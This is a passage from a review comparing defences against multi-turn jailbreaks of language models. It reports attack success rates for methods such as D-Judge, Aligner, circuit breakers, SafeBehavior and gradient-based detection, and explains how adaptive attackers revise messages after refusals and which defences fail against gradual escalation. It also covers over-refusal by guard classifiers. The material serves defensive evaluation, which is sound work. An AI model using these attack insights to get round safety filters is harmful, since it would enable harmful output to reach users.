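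Averages also hide large differences between attacks. ProAct cut the success rate of the chained questions from 75.5% to 43.4%, but cut that of the indirect approach only from 37.1% to 34.2%. Aligner's reductions were much more even in percentage points. As a share of each attack's original success rate, they were 39% for the attack that begins with small requests but only 13% for the team of models, mainly because the first attack succeeded much less often without the defence.

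### Why attackers can recover from a refusal

The attacks adapt to each answer. A scoring model on the attacker's side rates how much progress the answer represents, and another model uses the rating to revise the next message. When a filter blocks a message, the attacker can revise it and try again, perhaps with wording the filter misses. Gong and colleagues argue that this feedback is why detecting and blocking individual messages gives so little protection.

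Hu and colleagues designed the Neural Barrier Function (NBF) to defend against multi-turn attacks. In their tests on GPT-4o, it more than halved the success rate of gradual escalation and stopped nearly all indirect attacks. It performed much worse in Gong and colleagues' tests, where the success rate of gradual escalation fell only from 81.8% to 75.5% and that of indirect attacks from 37.1% to 28.9%.

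The difference may come from the filter's threshold, since very small changes to it greatly affected the original results. Gong and colleagues state that they followed each method's original settings, but NBF's designers had published results for several settings. The attacks probably also differed in how many revisions they allowed.

Gong and colleagues ran all the rival defences themselves and had less reason to tune them than to tune their own. They also had all five attacks use the scoring model's ratings in the same way to decide when to continue and when to revise. This makes the attacks easier to compare, but it also means every attack relied on the feedback D-Judge was designed to disrupt.

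### What Aligner does to ordinary answers

Aligner lowered the average ASR by 11 percentage points. To measure how much it worsens answers in ordinary use, Gong and colleagues applied it to GPT-4's answers on two tests. On MT-Bench, the average score fell from 8.99 to 8.21 out of 10. The largest fall, from 9.38 to 7.40, was on tasks that require extracting information from a text, where a small change can make an answer wrong.

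The loss was greater on IFEval, which checks whether an answer follows exact instructions, such as a required format. Under strict scoring, the share of prompts for which GPT-4 followed every instruction fell from 77% to 39%. A likely reason is that Aligner learned to make answers more helpful and harmless, and can break their format when it rewrites them. For example, if a user asks for a shopping list in exactly five lines and the aligner adds a sentence about food safety, the answer fails.

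Xu and colleagues also found that Aligner made answers to ordinary questions less accurate, because it can distort correct answers when it rewrites them. In their tests, it added about 30 seconds of delay, compared with under one second for Llama Guard. Their implementation may have been inefficient, but an aligner has to write a whole new answer, while a guard classifier only produces a label.

### D-Judge and the attacker's scoring model

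D-Judge rewrites each answer before sending it, changing how harmful the answer sounds but leaving its harmful content in place. It aims to keep the meaning but get a higher rating from the attacker's scoring model. The misleading rating encourages the attacker to continue with an approach that isn't working.

Suppose the scoring model rates answers from 1 to 5, and the attack moves to the next turn only if an answer scores higher than all earlier ones. Four answers that deserve scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 would take the attack to its goal. If D-Judge raises the first score to 4, the answers that deserve 3 and 4 no longer count as progress, and the attacker wastes attempts revising messages that were working. If it raises that score to 5, the attacker's software stops and reports success, although the answer contains little of what the attacker wanted.

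To build D-Judge, Gong and colleagues collected 17,988 moderately harmful answers and had a language model write several versions of each. Llama Guard rated how unsafe each version sounded. The researchers then trained a four-billion-parameter model to turn milder versions into more alarming ones, and trained it further to prefer the versions Llama Guard rated most unsafe. A separate model checks whether the original and the rewrite imply each other. If they don't, D-Judge tries again, up to five times.

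The published ASR of 8.6% measures the protected model's original answer when the attack ended, so the alarming rewrites do not distort it. Gong and colleagues also tested D-Judge against attackers who adapted to it, using the team-of-models attack. Warning the scoring model about rewriting made little difference, and the attack succeeded 17.0% of the time. When the attacker continued after receiving the highest score, the rate rose to 30.8%, compared with 73.0% without a defence.

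Newer scoring models were harder to mislead. With a four-point rating scale, D-Judge cut the attack's success rate from 51.6% to 6.4% when GPT-4o did the scoring, but from 65.2% to 34.8% when GPT-5.4 did. An attacker could both use a newer scoring model and avoid stopping early, but the published tests change only one of these at a time.

The main limitation of D-Judge, which Gong and colleagues acknowledge, is that an attacker can prepare the messages on another model and send them without using feedback from the defended system. D-Judge would probably not help in that case. A person who reads the answers also doesn't need a scoring model. For example, the office worker looking for her surprise party knows she wants the name of a restaurant, and D-Judge would preserve the name because removing it would change the answer's meaning.

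D-Judge also has drawbacks for other users, because an operator who can't identify attackers has to rewrite everyone's answers. Its rewriter is instructed to remove warnings and cautious wording, which a worried patient or an inexperienced electrician may need. When people reviewed 100 rewrites, they agreed with 90% of the automatic check's approvals, so about one approved rewrite in ten changed the amount of practical information. On ordinary tasks, D-Judge lowered the MT-Bench score to 8.34 but left the strict IFEval score at 77%. At the reported speed, with an average of 1.5 rewrites, a 300-token answer would take about 2.4 seconds longer.

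The same paper also reports results on models newer than GPT-4o. Without a defence, the team of models succeeded on 11.0% of goals against GPT-5.4 and 60.4% against Gemini 3 Flash. The attack therefore succeeded less often against undefended GPT-5.4 than against GPT-4o with any of the ten existing defences. D-Judge lowered the success rate to 2.6% on GPT-5.4 and 7.6% on Gemini 3 Flash.

### Two results for the same circuit-breaker model

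Gong and colleagues also tested the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 8B. The five attacks succeeded against it 17.0% of the time on average, compared with 45.6% for the original model. Adding D-Judge to the circuit-breaker version reduced the average to 3.0%. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues found in 2025 that a gradually escalating attack succeeded against the circuit-breaker version 54.2% of the time.

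The fairest comparison uses only Gong and colleagues' 18.9% result for gradual escalation. Against the original Llama 3, their attack succeeded 61.0% of the time and the earlier one 64.2%, so a generally weaker attack can't explain why circuit breakers did so much better in the 2026 test.

The choice of goals may explain part of the gap. Bullwinkel and colleagues used only ten goals, and success rates varied widely between them, so a different ten could have given a very different average. The two teams also used different judges and retry limits. In the Scale AI study, human attackers succeeded on about half of the behaviours, which suggests that 17.0% underestimates what a skilled attacker can do. Even so, circuit breakers gave some protection against these automated attacks.

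### The same defence on both kinds of attack

To see whether a single-turn defence also works over several turns, researchers need to test it on both kinds of attack with the same models and judges. Xu and colleagues did this for five defences, although only one of their thirteen attacks used several turns. That attack approached the harmful subject indirectly, and it succeeded 76% of the time against undefended Mistral and 68% against undefended Llama 3. Both are small models that predate 2025.

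The table shows the relative reduction in ASR, in percent. The single-turn columns are simple averages over the other twelve attacks. Hidden State Guard is a classifier that examines the protected model's hidden states before the model starts to answer.

| Defence | Mistral, single-turn | Mistral, multi-turn | Llama 3, single-turn | Llama 3, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reminder | 32 | 15 | 93 | 62 |
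| Llama Guard | 72 | 21 | 59 | 52 |
| Hidden State Guard | 93 | 32 | 96 | 46 |
| Aligner | 43 | 65 | 42 | 2 |
| Circuit breakers | 72 | 63 | 81 | 24 |

In nine of the ten comparisons, the defence gave less protection against the multi-turn attack than against the single-turn attacks. The gap was clearest for Hidden State Guard, which stopped nearly all the single-turn attacks but fewer than half of the otherwise successful multi-turn ones on either model. Xu and colleagues rank it as the most reliable of the five defences, but that ranking depends heavily on their test including twelve single-turn attacks and one multi-turn attack.

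With Mistral, Aligner did better on the multi-turn attack than on the average single-turn attack, but with Llama 3 it had almost no effect on the multi-turn attack. Its single-turn results also varied, from nearly 0% to 99%. Its protection seems to depend on the draft answers each attack gets from each model, so neither 65% nor 2% is a good estimate for a third model.

### Self-checks, reminders and the missing decoding-time tests

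Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeBehavior*, tested several defences that rely on the protected model's own judgement. In intention analysis, the model first works out what the user wants and then answers. In self-examination, it checks whether its answer is harmful. SafeBehavior, the team's own method, combines these ideas in three stages:

1. The model summarises the purpose of the request and refuses if it is clearly harmful.
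2. Otherwise the model drafts an answer, examines it and gives a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a jailbreak.
3. The software returns the draft if the score is below 0.3 and refuses if it is above 0.7. In between, the model revises the draft to remove the risky parts.

The multi-turn attack tried several versions of a conversation and continued the most promising ones. The table gives the percentage of goals the attack had reached by the end of each round.

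| Defence | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 72 | 82 | 86 |
| Intention analysis | 58 | 74 | 82 |
| Self-examination | 74 | 90 | 96 |
| Self-reminder | 56 | 68 | 72 |
| SafeBehavior | 12 | 14 | 14 |

The final column equals the overall success rate for each defence, which indicates that the rising figures are cumulative and so can't fall. Zhao and colleagues interpret the rise as a severe loss of protection in later rounds, but paraphrasing did worst in the first round, when the attack reached 72% of the goals. The attack then reached 36% of the remaining goals in the second round and 22% of those still left in the third. The table has no row for an undefended model, so it can't show how much paraphrasing or a self-reminder helped.

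Self-examination did worst on the multi-turn test, although it had limited five single-turn attacks on Qwen2.5 to an average attack success rate of about 5%. SafeBehavior uses a similar check and let through far fewer attacks. It also summarises the request and applies scoring rules, which may explain the difference, but the multi-turn test did not measure each stage separately. SafeBehavior raised no false alarms, but the undefended models also refused none of the harmless questions written to resemble ones a model might refuse. Those questions were therefore a weak test of over-refusal.

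SafeDecoding is missing from the multi-turn table because Zhao and colleagues tested it only on single-turn attacks. There it lowered the average ASR from 57% to 35% on Qwen2.5 and from 48% to 40% on Mistral, much smaller reductions than those originally reported on Vicuna. SafeDecoding also lowered Qwen2.5's estimated score on a short general-knowledge test from 0.67 to 0.37.

Xu and colleagues list SafeDecoding in their catalogue but did not test it, and Gong and colleagues did not include a decoding-time defence among their ten defences. TrajGuard's designers tested it on one multi-turn attack, but none of the comparisons by other teams covered here measures a decoding-time defence on multi-turn attacks. The prediction that SafeDecoding would barely react to a harmless-looking final question is therefore still based on its formula and training data.

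### Gradient-based detection in real conversations

A detector can also look for signs of a harmful request in the gradient, which shows how each of the model's weights affects the probability of a given output. GradSafe pairs the user's text with a compliant opening such as "Sure" and calculates the gradient for that opening. It then compares the result with a reference gradient from known unsafe prompts:

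$$S(x) = \cos\big(\nabla_{\theta}\,\mathcal{L}(x),\; g_{\text{unsafe}}\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the model's loss on the compliant opening after the text $x$, $\theta$ is a selected group of weights, and $g_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the reference gradient. A score near 1 means the two gradients point in nearly the same direction. The operator needs access to the weights, but the detector can run before the model writes an answer.

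GradSafe was designed for single prompts. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) applied it to groups of consecutive user messages and gave each conversation the highest score of any of its groups. The paper tested different group sizes on 537 human-written multi-turn jailbreaks.

The table shows performance for different group sizes, measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. WildChat is a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

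| Protected model and attack | Harmless conversations | One message | Three messages | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, written by people | Synthetic | – | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1, written by people | WildChat | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1, automated escalation | WildChat | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5, written by people | WildChat | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The detector looked almost perfect when a language model had written the harmless conversations, but it wrongly flagged a much larger share of real ones from WildChat. The 183 synthetic conversations covered subjects such as cooking and travel, and most had only two turns. The 2,000 WildChat conversations matched the attacks in length and included emotional, technical and politically sensitive discussions. With groups of three messages, and the threshold that had worked best on the synthetic conversations, the detector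 wrongly flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations and 90.9% of the real ones.

Some of the WildChat conversations counted as harmless contained jailbreak attempts. Sheta and colleagues kept them because they are part of normal traffic. Keeping them makes the false-alarm rate somewhat too high, but probably doesn't explain most of a rise that large. Even with a threshold chosen for real traffic, the best version caught only 51% of attacks while flagging 10% of the conversations counted as harmless.

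On Llama 3.1, adding more messages to each group made the detector worse. Sheta and colleagues suggest that harmless messages dilute the unsafe signal, much as ordinary text hides an odd string from a perplexity filter. This explanation does not fit Qwen2.5, where reading all the messages together worked best, although every version of the detector performed close to chance. An operator would therefore have to retest the group size and threshold for each model.

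The detector did worse on the automated attack than on the human-written ones. With groups of three messages, its AUC was 0.31, so it usually rated successful attacks as safer than ordinary conversations. The attacker's messages used neutral, formal language, and the harmful content appeared only in the model's answers, which the detector did not read. Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.15 on the same attacks with the same group size. But Sheta and colleagues gave it only the user's messages, although it can also check answers, so the result does not show how well it works in normal use.

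### A classifier for medical chatbots

*MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) studies conversations in which a patient keeps pressing a chatbot for medical advice. It extends 466 questions from an existing patient-safety test to four turns each, with a language model choosing how to respond to each refusal. The first-turn questions had no adversarial wording, yet GPT-4.1-mini gave unsafe answers to 34.8% of them. The rate rose to 77.7% by the second turn and 78.8% by the fourth. When the follow-up messages were fixed in advance instead, the final rate was 58.6%.

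Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at nearly the same rate, 31.8%, but ended at 4.1% with the same attacker. Sheoran and Hao describe this as a 19-fold difference from GPT-4.1-mini that a single-turn test could not show. However, they measured each turn separately, and a patient who receives dangerous advice in the first answer still has it even if the model refuses the next three requests. At least 31.8% of the conversations with Claude therefore included an unsafe answer.

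Claude's result also depended on which model wrote the attacks. At the second turn, Claude gave unsafe answers 28.3% of the time when GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks and 49.4% of the time when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Later turns aren't a reliable measure of this effect's size, because Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the attacker, refused to write 54% of the fourth messages, and the software passed these refusals to the chatbot as if a patient had written them.

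Sheoran and Hao defended GPT-4.1-mini with a classifier that read the user's message together with the earlier conversation. If it detected one of five medical risks, the software prefixed the message with a note that named the risk and reminded the model how to respond. This lowered the unsafe rate at the fourth turn from 78.8% to 26.6%, but the rate at the second turn was still 46.1%.

The classifier identified the correct type of risk 95.5% of the time at the first turn but only 48.5% at the fourth. Most of these errors did little damage, because the classifier still recognised that the message was risky and the model still received a note.

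But the same classifier flagged 45% of 100 harmless questions from XSTest. With Claude Sonnet as the classifier, the rate was 16%. A false alarm adds a note and doesn't block the message, so it may only make the answer more cautious, but a patient could still miss useful advice. The high rate also makes it unclear how much the classifier contributed. A simple comparison would be to put a general safety note before every message. If that worked nearly as well, the operator would not need the classifier.

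### Comparing results between studies

Success rates for the same attack on the same model can differ widely between studies. Without a defence, the indirect attack succeeded against Llama 3 8B in 68.0% of cases in Xu and colleagues' tests and 23.9% in Gong and colleagues'. Both teams took their goals from HarmBench, but they used different judges and attack procedures. This 44-percentage-point gap is larger than the effect of any existing add-on defence in Gong and colleagues' main comparison.

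The thresholds for success also differ. Gong and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when the answer received the highest harmfulness score, while Sheoran and Hao counted an answer as unsafe if it scored 3 or higher on a five-point scale. For five answers scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the first rule would give a rate of 20% and the second 60%. A relative reduction makes it easier to compare defences with different starting rates, but it can't correct for a judge that counts partly harmful answers or an attacker with more retries.

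Over-refusal is the largest gap in the evidence for guard classifiers. Gong and colleagues measured ordinary performance for Aligner and D-Judge but not for Qwen3Guard, the strongest existing defence in their comparison, with an average ASR of 40.4%. It is therefore unclear how much of its advantage came from recognising harmful content and how much from being stricter.

Of these studies, only Sheta et al. measured false alarms on a large set of real multi-turn conversations. The threshold that seemed acceptable on synthetic conversations was unusable on the real ones. The other defences might hold up better because they do not use gradients, but results on short harmless questions are not enough to show this.

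Attackers who know the defence may also do better than these figures suggest. Nasr and colleagues reported in October 2025 that adaptive attacks broke most of the defences they tested, so tests with fixed attacks may overstate protection. The multi-turn attacks in Gong and colleagues' comparison responded to the model's answers, but the team tested only one of the eleven defences, D-Judge, against attackers who knew about it.
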